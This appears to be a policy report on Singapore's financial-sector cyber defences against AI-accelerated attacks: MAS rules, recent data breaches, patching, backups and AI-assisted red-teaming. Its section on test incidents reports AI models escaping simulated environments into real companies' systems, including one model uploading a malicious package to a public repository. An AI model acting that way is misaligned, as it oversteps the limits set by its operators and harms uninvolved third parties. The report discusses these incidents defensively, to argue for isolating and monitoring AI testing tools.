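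The evidence from the field therefore supports MAS's April advice to check basic defences at least as well as it supports the more novel demands. However, the NCSC published a judgement about a trend without giving a count, and the September starting point may partly reflect investigators learning what to look for. An agency is also more likely to recognise AI in a noisy attack than in a quiet one, so the known cases may be the clumsier ones.

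### The breaches at Azalea and UOB Kay Hian

Within days of these reports, two financial firms in Singapore disclosed thefts of customer data. Both disclosures came in the first three days of December, and MAS put the sector on heightened alert.

Azalea Investment Management, which gives investors access to private equity funds, learned on 26 November that someone had broken into its systems, and disclosed the breach on 1 December. Lim (2026) reports in *Data breach at Azalea Investment Management affects 87,000 users* that about 87,000 people were affected. The intruder had access to personal information that might have included names, email and home addresses, phone numbers, nationality, passport numbers and NRIC (Singapore national identity) numbers. Azalea has said that the intrusion took place in November, but not when it began.

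The firm hired outside specialists and notified MAS, the police and the privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which is investigating. It promised to contact the affected investors and bondholders within 30 days. Azalea reported no unauthorised transactions and said scheduled payments, including those on its bonds, would go ahead.

The breach at UOB Kay Hian, a brokerage, happened on 30 November. The firm disclosed it three days later, on the evening of 3 December, in a filing to the stock exchange. Tay (2026), in *UOB-Kay Hian and Azalea hit by data breaches*, put the number of people who may have been affected at about 85,000, in two groups:

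- For about 82,600 clients who receive electronic statements, the exposed data may include trading account numbers, trust or margin balances, holdings and transactions.
- For about 2,400 people who had applied for accounts, it may include names, identity or passport numbers and contact details.

The intruder took the data from systems that support account opening and electronic statements, according to AsiaOne's *UOB Kay Hian hit by cyberattack* (2026). The firm found no evidence that the intruder had obtained login details or one-time passwords, traded without permission or moved clients' assets. Its main trading and settlement systems kept running. It has contacted the affected clients. The firm's figures, like Azalea's, are preliminary.

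The Azalea data would help a fraudster impersonate someone's investment manager. The UOB Kay Hian data is arguably worse, because a caller who can recite a client's recent trades sounds like the client's broker. Both firms warned customers about impersonation.

MAS announced the heightened alert on 3 December. AsiaOne's *UOB Kay Hian, Azalea cyberattacks* (2026) reported that MAS was working with financial institutions to strengthen their defences and following up with both firms to find and fix the root causes. MAS also said the incidents were part of a worldwide rise in breaches, in which attackers increasingly use AI tools to hit more targets faster. Xinhua's *Singapore central bank steps up cyber vigilance after breaches at 2 firms* (2026) quoted MAS as saying, "These cyber criminals will be persistent in their attacks."

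MAS did not say that AI was behind the two breaches. Its remark about AI concerned attackers in general, and by early December neither it nor the firms had published a cause for either breach. There is also no public finding that the same attacker was responsible for both, despite their timing. Investigators may eventually be able to tell whether AI was used, since the agentic frameworks that the NCSC described leave a lot of traces. Until they report, the breaches are evidence that firms in Singapore are losing customer data, but they do not support either of Chia's claims.

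Neither firm is on the task force's published list of members. UOB, the bank, is on it, but UOB Kay Hian is a separate company.

### Continuum or break

Tan told Parliament in May that Mythos was part of a continuum and that AI amplified an existing systemic risk. Others have described a break, including the NCSC, which titled its response to the Zero Energy results *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Tan had rejected almost the same words seven months earlier.

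Part of the disagreement is about whether Mythos was special, and the evidence on this favours Tan. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos version on The Last Ones, which AISI took as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, also argued that Mythos was not an isolated breakthrough, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and the progress that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported with its own system.

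The pace of progress fits less well with a smooth continuum. AISI measures the length of tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means growing nearly sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold. Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. Both models were also scoring close to 100% on its existing tasks, so those tasks can't show how much further the models' ability extends.

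The clearest jump appears to be on AISI's Zero Energy test, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run and its successor succeeded in every run that finished. But a pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look sudden, because a model that gets through nine-tenths of a network scores the same as one that never gets started. On Irregular's 226 separate challenges, the same two models scored 15% and 38%, which is a big improvement within one generation but more gradual than AISI's results suggest.

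Tan's description of AI as an "amplifier" has held up well against what attackers do. He said in May that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous AI agents running whole campaigns, though he thought it was only a matter of time. The attacks that the NCSC described in November were faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones. In its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expected AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

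The word may be less fair for what comes next. Tan's view implies that banks should do the same work as before, only faster, and the November attacks suggest that this would stop most current attacks. But the Zero Energy results suggest that some defences could fail in ways that speed alone won't fix. AISI's network followed much of the standard advice, and the models still found routes through it that its designers had not foreseen. At $168 for a typical run, an attacker could try 100 similar networks for under $17,000, so a bank could no longer count on being too much trouble to attack.

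In its letter to boards, sent the day Tan spoke, CSA came closer to describing a break from past threats. A bank can prepare for both possibilities by fixing old weaknesses first, since attackers are now using AI to find them, and by testing whether its security team would notice an intrusion that takes only a few hours.

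## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster

To fix its old weaknesses, a bank first has to know what systems it runs. It then has to find the flaws, decide which matter most, patch them or block attacks on them some other way, test each change, release it, and be able to restore the system from a backup if all of that fails. Faster attackers leave less time for every step. The hardest decision is how much testing to give up for speed, because a bad patch can cause as long an outage as an attack.

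MAS deals with these steps in several documents.

| Document | What it covers here | Force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on Cyber Hygiene (version for banks) | Patches, secure settings, administrator accounts | Binding since 10 May 2024 |
| Notices on Technology Risk Management | Now: a limit on downtime. Proposed: inventories, change testing, monitoring, backups | Current version binding; amendments would bind 12 months after MAS publishes the final text |
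| Advisory of 17 April 2026 | Patching speed, temporary shields, recovery, use of AI | Advice |
| Guidelines on third-party risk and on operational risk | Suppliers, management of changes | Proposed in March; would take effect six months after MAS issues them |
| Assessments and action plans | Patching at scale, change testing, recovery | Announced in July for key institutions; no published text |

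There is no public sign that MAS has finalised the proposals. Even if it published the amended notices this month, they would not bind anyone until December 2027, so MAS must rely largely on the April advisory until then. Besides basic defences, faster patching and the use of AI in security, the advisory recommends that firms ensure their systems and security staff can handle a heavier load, exchange threat information and track what new models can do, according to Waystone.

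### Listing systems and suppliers

In June MAS proposed that institutions keep a complete, current inventory of their IT assets, including open-source and third-party components, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026). The components are the difficult part to inventory because a firm can have them without knowing it. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that keeps logs for Java programs. Many firms had never knowingly installed it. It had arrived inside a product they bought, or inside another component (a transitive dependency). Without a list of components in which to look up Log4j, a firm had to search its servers and question its suppliers while attacks were already under way.

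IMAS, the investment managers' association, told MAS in its *Response to Consultation Report* (2026) that its members generally welcomed the clearer rules as a baseline. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of more than 150 financial and related firms in Asia, was less positive. Its members said buyers often cannot see what is inside commercial software, and asked MAS to concentrate on "material and critical dependencies". They expected that just listing cryptographic assets would take several years.

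ASIFMA is right about the difficulty, but a bank can't judge whether a component is material until it knows the component is there. A sensible compromise is to start with internet-facing and critical systems without excluding the rest. ASIFMA's members also proposed leaving out non-production environments, which do not run live services, but including development and test environments according to their risk. Those categories overlap, so MAS would have to make clear what is exempt. Internet-facing test systems certainly belong on the list. Digital Watch's *Singapore advisory warns frontier AI could accelerate cybersecurity risks* reports that CSA's April advice included securing or disconnecting them, which a bank can't do if it has forgotten they exist.

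A bank also has to choose between a list that staff maintain by hand and one built by tools that search the network automatically. The manual list is cheap but goes out of date quickly. ASIFMA worried that a duty to stay "up-to-date" would in effect force firms to buy discovery tools, and those for cryptography are not yet widely available. An auditor can check either kind of list in an afternoon by picking 20 machines from the network's traffic records and looking for them on the list. If three are missing, the bank is probably failing to patch many machines.

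The inventory is worth stealing because an attacker could use it to decide where to look. ASIFMA suggested that supervisors inspect it in a "reading room" instead of taking copies, which seems a fair request.

Firms also need a list of their suppliers. Under guidelines MAS proposed on 6 March, a firm would send MAS a register of its third-party arrangements twice a year, covering at least the material ones and, where possible, important subcontractors. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS seeks feedback on proposed Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) adds that firms should understand their concentration risk, meaning how much they depend on one provider or one place. The supplier register and the asset inventory are much more useful when linked, because when a supplier announces a flaw, a bank first needs to know which of its services run on that supplier's product.

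### Finding the flaws

Traditional scanners compare the software versions on each machine with a public list of known flaws. They can check thousands of machines quickly but can't find flaws that nobody has reported. AI models can find such flaws by reading source code or probing a running program. The April advisory asks institutions to use them for this and, as Chia explained in July, for secure coding. Catching a flaw while a programmer is still writing the code is by far the easiest option, because no customer depends on that code yet.

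When AI finds a flaw in software that a bank wrote, the bank's own programmers, who may already be busy, must fix it. If a supplier wrote the software, the bank can only report the flaw, shield the system and wait for a fix. A bank should therefore arrange for people to handle the results before it uses a powerful model to search all its systems.

A short list of findings can be a bad sign, because scanners without permission to log in to a machine can examine only its outside and report few problems. Better measures are, first, the share of listed systems that the bank has scanned properly in the past week or month and, second, the share of findings that have a named person responsible for them.

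### Deciding what to fix first

Two calculations illustrate why a bank needs to act quickly and prioritize well. The figures are invented, except for the five-day row, which uses the average Mandiant measured for 2023.

In the first case, a bank needs 14 days from the release of a patch to install it on every machine. If attackers take 21 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes a week before them and is not exposed. If they take one day, it is exposed for 13 days.

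| Attackers' exploit is ready after | 14-day patching | 7-day patching | 3-day patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 days exposed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 days | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 day | 13 | 6 | 2 |

The periods in the table start when the patch is released. If attackers knew of the flaw earlier, the bank was exposed before it could patch it.

In the second calculation, the bank can make 150 fixes a month, which was enough when it received 140 findings a month. AI tools then raise that to 400 findings a month, and the backlog grows by 250 a month. After six months, 1,500 fixes are waiting, which is ten months' work. If the bank fixes flaws in the order it finds them, a dangerous one found that day will wait ten months. If the team doubled its output to 300 fixes a month, the backlog would still grow by 100 a month.

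Suppose, though, that only 40 of the 400 monthly findings are dangerous. The original team can fix all 40 and still have capacity for 110 others, provided it can identify the dangerous ones. If the team ranks one in ten of these too low, four dangerous flaws are added to the backlog each month.

How firms rank flaws deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many start from a standard severity score, which runs from 0 to 10 and mostly reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage would follow. The score is free and consistent, but by itself it doesn't account for where the software is used. A flaw scoring 9.8 on an isolated machine may matter less than one scoring 6.5 on the server where customers log in. CSA's immediate advice in April was to patch all critical and high-severity flaws, Dawn reported. That is a good rule while such flaws are few, but once a bank has more than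 it can patch, the rule doesn't help it choose which to fix first.

Lists of flaws that criminals are known to be exploiting, such as the one published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, give much stronger evidence of danger, but a flaw normally gets onto the list only after somebody has been attacked. A bank also needs to use its own knowledge of which systems matter. Writing about MAS's earlier cyber hygiene rules, Conventus Law (2019) said that the time allowed for a repair should depend on both the risk from the flaw and how critical the affected system is. A workable order is to fix flaws under active attack first, then serious flaws on systems that outsiders can reach, then the rest by importance.

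Even that order can miss weaknesses that have no patch and often no severity score. The attacks that the NCSC described in November relied on forgotten passwords and unprotected connections, which belong in the same queue as flaws that can be patched.

Average patching time is a poor measure of success. A team can fix 140 easy flaws in two days each, leave ten hard ones open for half a year, and still have an excellent average. The age of the oldest dangerous flaw is a better measure. An action plan for MAS should include it, along with the number of flaws the bank finds each month and the number it can fix, because without the last two figures nobody can tell whether the bank is catching up or falling behind.

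### Patching or shielding

The Notice on Cyber Hygiene (MAS, 2024) already requires banks to patch every system within a time "commensurate with the risks posed by each vulnerability". It sets no fixed number of days, so banks must patch faster as attackers speed up, even if the notice doesn't change. A bank that waits for its monthly maintenance weekend to fix a flaw that attackers can use within a day would struggle to show that its timing matched the risk.

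Where no patch exists, the notice requires the bank to reduce the risk with other controls. The April advisory extends the idea to patches that a bank can't install immediately, and gives virtual patching as an example.

Virtual patching blocks attacks on faulty software without changing the software itself. It uses a rule, usually in a firewall that inspects incoming requests. Suppose a program fails when somebody enters more than 1,000 characters in a name field. The rule rejects any request with a longer name before it reaches the program. Staff can often write and install such a rule in hours, without restarting anything, and can remove it just as quickly if it blocks real customers.

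Attackers can sometimes get past a firewall rule that shields an unpatched program by rewording the attack so that it no longer matches the rule. With Log4j, attackers began within days to disguise the text that triggered the flaw. An intruder already inside the network may also reach the program by a route that avoids the firewall. A bank should test each rule by running several variations of the real exploit against it, and should give every rule an expiry date. Without one, the rule tends to become permanent, and the system stays unpatched even after staff have forgotten why the rule exists.

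The more drastic alternative is to switch off the vulnerable function or disconnect the system. This is the most reliable protection but also the most disruptive, since customers lose the service. It is often the right choice for an old document-sharing server, but for a payment system the outage may be worse than the risk.

### Testing a patch before release

Rahmat Lim & Partners report that MAS has observed a significant number of IT incidents at financial institutions resulting from poor change management. MAS therefore proposes that institutions test all changes to critical systems before they go live, assess how a failed change would affect connected systems, and have a way to recover. The operational risk guidelines MAS proposed in March would also strengthen change management, according to CMS's *MAS Consultations on Third Party Risk Management & Updated Operational Risk Management*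 (2026).

The best-known example of what can go wrong is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. The American security company sent its customers a routine update defining which suspicious behaviour its software should detect. The file was incompatible with the software, but a bug in the company's checking program let it through. Windows computers that received the file crashed, and many could not restart. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world lost services.

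The CrowdStrike update changed detection rules and did not patch a vulnerability. But CrowdStrike sent out such updates quickly, to all customers at once, because attackers move fast, which is also why banks now want to patch quickly. Some customers had chosen to run slightly older versions of the software as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of update.

A full test of a core banking system can take weeks, because staff check everything from cash withdrawals to month-end interest. A quick test of the most important functions might take an hour if the bank has automated it. Most banks will need the full test for ordinary changes and the quick one for urgent patches, with temporary protection in place while either runs. Automated tests are the best investment because they speed up urgent patching without making it riskier.

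ASIFMA pointed out that some changes, such as deleting a user account or restarting equipment, are impractical to test beforehand, and asked for an exception where testing is "not applicable". The request is reasonable, but a team under pressure will be tempted to call an awkward patch untestable, so someone outside the team should approve each use of the exception. A rising number of approvals would be an early warning of overuse.

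### Releasing it in stages, and going back

Because no test copy behaves exactly like the live system, a bank can release a patch in stages and treat the first few live machines as a further test. It might install the patch on 1% of its machines, watch them for an hour, go on to 10%, and then do the rest. If CrowdStrike's file had been released this way, it would have crashed the first group within minutes and gone no further. The company has since introduced staged releases for these updates and given customers more control over when they receive them.

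Patching in stages leaves the last machines vulnerable while the bank watches the first. A bank can reduce this risk by shortening the stages for urgent patches and patching internet-facing machines early. The first group must also include every important type of machine, because testing a patch only on office laptops doesn't show how it affects payment servers. The bank will still miss faults that are slow to appear, such as one that shows up only in the month-end accounts.

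If a patch breaks something, the bank needs to roll back to the version that worked. This is simple if the patch changed only the program, but much harder if it also changed how a database stores its records, because customers may have since made thousands of transactions in a format the old program can't read. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Rollback also reopens the original flaw, so the shield should stay up until the replacement patch is running reliably.

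MAS's limit on downtime complicates these choices. Its current notices allow each critical system at most four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12-month period. Some institutions have not been counting partial or intermittent disruptions, and MAS proposes to state explicitly that they must. ASIFMA objected that minor faults might then use up the allowance, and argued that security patching should not count as unscheduled downtime.

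Counting emergency restarts toward the downtime limit would give a bank that has already used three and a half hours a reason to put off an urgent patch. Exempting everything connected with patching would let a bank describe a botched release as maintenance. MAS could exempt the time a patch normally needs and count any outage the patch causes beyond that.

### Restoring from backup

Attackers who want a ransom often try to destroy backups first. MAS therefore proposes that institutions keep an immutable or offline copy of the data their important services need. Nobody, including the bank's own administrators, can alter or delete an immutable copy for a set period. An offline copy has no connection to the network. MAS also asked in its consultation whether to require both.

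ASIFMA's members wanted to choose between offline and immutable copies. They argued that offline copies are usually older, so a bank that restores from one loses more of its recent data. If the bank makes its offline copy at midnight and is attacked at six in the evening, it has to reconstruct 18 hours of transactions from other records. An immutable copy can be much more recent and quicker to restore. The members also warned that a rule covering too much data would slow the recovery of the important data.

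Relying on an immutable copy alone is reasonable for most systems. But an immutable copy, unlike a disconnected one, depends on the storage software working as designed, and frontier models are good at finding flaws in software. The extra cost of keeping both seems justified for account balances and a few other records that a bank could not survive losing.

Either kind of copy may lack the keys needed to decrypt it, or may contain the intruder's hidden access if the break-in went unnoticed for weeks. The only convincing test is to rebuild a whole service on clean machines, time it, and compare the result with the bank's own targets for downtime and data loss. The team must also patch the rebuilt system before reconnecting it, or the attacker can return the same way.

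Backups can't undo data theft. Even if Azalea and UOB Kay Hian restored every system, someone else would still have their customers' details.

### Flaws that many banks share

When several banks use the same software, a newly discovered flaw exposes all of them at once, and usually none of them can write the patch.

In April 2025, criminals attacked Toppan Next Tech, a printing company that produced customer letters for banks. The attack may have exposed statements and letters of about 8,200 DBS customers and about 3,000 customers of Bank of China's Singapore branch. Neither bank's own systems were breached, so faster patching at the banks would not have helped.

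Banks can act mostly through their contracts with suppliers. Under the March proposals, agreements with important suppliers would include rights to information and inspection, prompt reporting of adverse events, security obligations and controls on subcontracting, according to CMS. An institution that learns of a problem with widespread impact would have to tell MAS as soon as possible. These contract terms help a large bank negotiating with a printing company much more than a small fund manager using a global cloud provider with standard terms. AIMA (2026), which represents hedge funds and similar managers, asked MAS to recognise "the practical realities of outsourced and cloud-based operating models".

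The binding Cyber Hygiene notice already exempts a bank from a requirement if the bank cannot control the system directly, cannot make the provider comply, and cannot reasonably switch to a provider that would. This exception is fair to the individual bank, but it is most likely to apply to dominant suppliers, where a single flaw would do the most harm.

Each bank knows its own suppliers, but only MAS would see from the twice-yearly registers that, say, 60 firms depend on the same file-transfer product. MAS could then warn all 60 at once and press the supplier for a date for the fix. Its strongest threat under the proposed guidelines is to ask institutions to leave a supplier that refuses to cooperate with MAS after an incident. That threat isn't very credible against a supplier that everyone uses, because a mass departure would itself be disruptive.

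MAS also proposes to exempt firms' use of financial market infrastructures and utilities from the third-party guidelines, because a bank cannot realistically audit the national payment system. Firms would still need plans in case one of these services fails. Operators of designated payment systems have their own Notice on Technology Risk Management, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management* shows, so they are responsible for patching those systems.

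While a supplier works on its patch, the bank can shield the product, restrict who can reach it, or move the service to a second supplier. Switching suppliers is the most expensive option and works best when the bank has set up the second supplier in advance. Before paying for one, the bank should compare the two suppliers' component lists, because both products could share a vulnerable component. In 2021, for example, a firm could easily have switched from one product containing Log4j to another.

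## Testing systems with AI, and controlling the AI that does it

Patching fixes flaws one at a time, but intruders usually combine several. Two flaws that each rank low in a patching queue may together create an attack path, such as a route from a public website to customers' bank statements. Red teams look for these paths, and since 1 July 2026 MAS has required key institutions to use AI in the search.

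### What MAS requires

The requirement applies to internet-facing critical systems. MAS's existing notices define a critical system as one whose failure would significantly disrupt an institution's operations or materially affect its service to customers. For a bank, the systems covered are probably online banking, the servers behind its mobile app, and the connections other firms use to send it payment instructions. Chia asked institutions to identify potential attack paths to critical services and sensitive customer data.

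The mention of customer data should affect which systems a bank tests. At UOB Kay Hian, the intruder took client data without disrupting the main trading systems. A bank that chose systems only by how much harm an outage would cause might leave out the ones that hold identity documents. Testing every internet-facing system that stores sensitive data or provides a route to it would be safer.

Chia's wording leaves some doubt about how much testing is enough. In a traditional red team exercise, the testers follow the attack path, and most of the bank's defenders don't know about the exercise. But a bank could "identify" a potential path by studying a copy of the system, without learning whether its security team would notice a real intruder. Banks badly need to know this, since recent models can get through a practice network in hours.

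MAS has not published the text of the requirement, and Chia's speech left several questions open:

- which institutions are "key" (MAS designates seven banks as systemically important in Singapore, but has not said that the same list applies here, and that list would leave out SGX and NETS)
- which models count as advanced
- when the first exercise is due and how often to repeat it
- whether a firm may test a copy, or rely entirely on its own staff
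- what the firm must report to MAS, and how quickly it must make repairs.

The institutions concerned presumably know the answers, but outsiders can't tell whether a bank that used one model to test one website for an afternoon would have complied. Everyone else has only the milder request in the April advisory.

MAS plans to share the lessons from these exercises with the industry, but there is no public sign yet that it has. MAS will have to decide how much detail to share and when, because an attack path that one bank has closed may still be open at another. It could reasonably send supervised firms a description of each type of weakness once the tested bank has fixed its own, and publish only general patterns. British regulators already do something like this in a yearly summary of their own testing scheme's findings.

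### How it differs from earlier testing schemes

That British scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014, and the Bank of England runs it with the other financial regulators. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, a common framework that national authorities apply. It has since aligned TIBER-EU with the testing rules in the Digital Operational Resilience Act. In Singapore, ABS published guidelines on simulated attacks in 2018, with MAS's support. All of these are intelligence-led, meaning that specialists first research which groups are likely to attack the firm and how those groups work, and testers then imitate them.

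| | CBEST and TIBER-EU | The July requirement, as Chia described it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The habits of likely attackers | Any path that an AI model can help to find |
| Systems | Live systems that support important services | Critical internet-facing systems |
| Testers | Specialists, usually from outside the firm | Not stated |
| Do the defenders know? | Only a small control group does | Not stated |
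| Length | Months (TIBER-EU now sets at least 12 weeks for the attack phase) | Not stated |

An intelligence-led test is more realistic. It shows whether a particular kind of attacker would succeed and whether anyone would notice, and it can expose failures unrelated to software, such as an alarm that nobody had the authority to act on at night. But it is too slow and expensive for a bank to repeat every time its systems change. It also follows only a few scenarios, so it reveals little about other attack paths.

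A bank can run AI tests after every major release, and they can check far more combinations of flaws than the older exercises. The obvious way to combine the two is to keep the long exercise every few years, use AI testing in between, and have human testers try the AI's most worrying attack paths against defenders who aren't expecting them. A bank that replaced the long exercise with cheaper AI testing would learn more about its software but less about how its staff respond to an attack.

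### Which models a bank can use

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Fintech News Singapore. In May, Singapore's government did not have access to the model, and apparently neither did its banks. Chia did not say in July whether any local bank had since joined the programme. He asked firms to use "available" models, so MAS apparently does not expect every bank to obtain a restricted one.

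A bank's options have improved because public models have caught up. However, GPT-6.2 Astra had its safeguards off when it beat AISI's hardest practice network, so the public version may refuse to do the same work for an ordinary customer. A bank should therefore ask the supplier what it offers to verified defenders, well before the exercise is due.

Banks can also lose access to a model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). MAS's requirement also began on 1 July, so a bank that had built its testing around one of those models would have lost nearly three weeks of preparation. Oh reported in May that the Singapore government was developing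 its own security tools, partly to avoid depending on any single outside provider. Few banks could do that, but any bank could approve and test a second model in advance.

One candidate is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files so that anyone can run it on their own computers. Tan Kiat How forecast in May that such models would match Mythos within months. Epoch AI, a research group, put them six to seven months behind the leading closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). That would make the best of them about as capable as the closed models of March or April, when Mythos appeared, so Tan's forecast looks roughly right. Criminals can download these models too, and no supplier can cut off their access. A bank has good reason to test with one even if it can get something stronger, because the result shows what an attacker could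 do without anyone's permission.

| | Capability | Cost | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Potentially the strongest, with fewer refusals for approved work | Set by the supplier, plus the time needed to gain approval | Data usually goes to the supplier |
| Public | Now very strong, but safeguards may block some tests | Low fee per run | Data usually goes to the supplier |
| Open-weight | Some months behind | No fee to a supplier if the bank runs it, but expensive hardware and skilled staff | Data can stay inside the bank |

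The fee for using a model should rarely be the deciding factor. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost AISI $168, so ten runs on each of 20 systems would cost $33,600, though a bank's systems may be larger than AISI's and cost more to test. But if each of those 200 runs produced three findings that took half an hour each to check, skilled staff would need 300 hours, and most banks have a greater shortage of skilled staff than of money for software.

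Confidentiality is harder to settle because the record of a successful exercise contains directions for breaking into the bank. Before sending any of it to a supplier, the bank needs to know how long the supplier keeps it, whether it trains models on it, and which employees can read it. The last point is easy to overlook, but a supplier that monitors for misuse may well flag this kind of work for an employee to review. One solution is to use the strongest hosted model on a copy of the system with invented customer data, and to run an open-weight model inside the bank for source code it won't share.

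### Setting up an exercise

A bank that wants to test the website where people open accounts should begin with a written question, such as whether an outsider could reach the identity documents that applicants upload. It should then list the systems the testers may touch and the neighbouring ones they may not. The website might rely on one company to verify passports and another to host it, and the bank owns neither company's systems.

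The bank's inventory is a good but insufficient source for this list. Tan said most breaches start from assets nobody is managing, including forgotten internet-facing systems and cloud accounts that staff opened without telling the IT department. A useful exercise therefore includes a search for systems missing from the inventory. The AI can suggest candidates, but a person should confirm that each one belongs to the bank before anyone tests it, because a system with a similar name or address may belong to someone else.

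Singapore's Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, so permission to test has to be in writing and come from someone entitled to give it. It should specify the systems, the dates, the AI models and the people who can stop the exercise. Someone other than the testers' manager should sign it. The bank can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers, so it needs their agreement or has to leave their systems out. Any outside firm it hires for penetration testing needs a licence from CSA.

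### When models under test reached real companies

This documentation assumes that the AI will stay inside the test environment. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the models' instructions described their environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers download components for their own software.

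Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they did not act as the company wants. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government testers reported another case, separate from these four.

Meta and Google had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same to three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

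A bank can't estimate how often this happens from a handful of cases. But Anthropic, Meta and Google have more experience of running these models than any bank, so a bank has reason to expect it could make the same mistake. In Anthropic's incidents, somebody set up the network wrongly, and then the model carried on when it should have stopped. A bank can do little about the model's judgement, so it has to set up the network correctly.

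Telling a model that it is in a simulation, or that it must not leave a certain network, does not prevent it from leaving that network. Separate equipment that the model can't alter should block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the list needs an entry that covers only that service. Before the exercise, and again after every change to the set-up, a member of staff should try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test network. The exercise should not start if the attempt succeeds.

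The uploaded package posed a different sort of risk, because it could have affected people who had no connection with the test. The barrier must therefore stop the model from publishing or sending anything, as well as from logging in elsewhere. The model's accounts should also expire when the exercise ends, and someone should watch the model and be able to cut it off immediately.

Full isolation is impossible when the target is a live website. The bank can get most of the benefit by letting the model work freely on a sealed copy of the site. People can then confirm the important paths on the live site, with any AI help limited to approved addresses. The copy will differ from the live site in places, so this method will miss some paths, but that seems better than letting an unpredictable tool run unrestricted among real customers' accounts.

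The plan should also cover what happens if something gets out. The testers stop, keep the logs, and tell the owner of the other system at once, while the bank informs MAS and takes legal advice. Working this out during the incident would waste hours that the other company could use to protect itself.

Elysia Tan (2026) writes in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that, as of October, Singapore's government had received no reports of an unsupervised AI agent carrying out a cyberattack on its agencies' systems, and was reviewing its safeguards. The statement was about attacks on government agencies, so it doesn't show how often tests go wrong at banks.

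### From findings to repairs

Models sometimes report attack paths that don't exist, so a tester who did not run the model should reproduce each finding on the copy before the bank acts on it. Someone should also read the model's logs, including those from runs with no findings, because an attempt to leave the approved area matters even if the barrier stopped it.

An attack path usually has several links, and cutting any one closes it. Unlike ordinary patching, this lets the bank choose which link to cut. If eight of twelve known paths pass through the same administrator account, restricting that account closes all eight, perhaps in an afternoon. The other flaws still need repair, since a later model may find a way around the restriction, but they are less urgent.

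A bank can most easily draw the wrong conclusion when retesting, because AI models don't do the same thing every time. Suppose a model reached the identity documents in three of ten attempts before the repair. One failed attempt afterward is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the model already failed seven times out of ten. Ten failures in a row are much more convincing, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had changed nothing. The tester should also try the original path by hand to check directly whether it is closed.

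Even a good result goes out of date, since one generation of models failed on AISI's hardest network and the next succeeded. The report to the board should therefore give the model's name and the date beside every result.

### The October guidelines and a bank's own security tools

The guidelines MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all AI that financial institutions use, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They therefore cover both customer chatbots and the AI tools a bank uses to attack its own systems, and the attack tools can probably do more damage.

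The guidelines take effect in two stages. MAS expects firms to meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, as Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. Digital Policy Alert describes the first stage as oversight and risk management systems, and the second as life-cycle controls and capabilities. Key institutions have had to use AI for red teaming since July 2026, 27 months before MAS expects the life-cycle controls to be in place. A phased start makes sense for a bank with hundreds of low-risk AI tools, but the incidents at the AI companies are a strong argument for controlling the red team's tools first.

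The board and senior management should oversee AI risk, decide how much of it the firm will accept, and assign responsibility for managing it. For a testing tool, the board might require a person's approval before any AI acts on a live payment system. A named executive would be responsible for the tool, and someone outside the testing team would approve exceptions.

MAS's November 2025 consultation draft called for an accurate, up-to-date inventory of AI use cases, systems and models, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. A useful entry for a red-teaming tool would list the model's version and supplier, the accounts it can use and the networks it can reach. Some tools will be easy to miss, because suppliers may add AI to existing products through an update, as Fintech News Singapore points out. A scanner that the bank bought years ago could then start sending data to a model without anyone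 having decided that it should.

**Life-cycle controls.** The bank would test the tool before first use, monitor it while it runs, and test it again when the supplier changes the underlying model. For most AI, the main check is whether the answers are right. A red-teaming tool also has to stay within its limits, so one test should give it the opportunity to attack a system just outside the scope. When the bank retires the tool, it should delete the tool's accounts, because an intruder could exploit an unused account with wide access.

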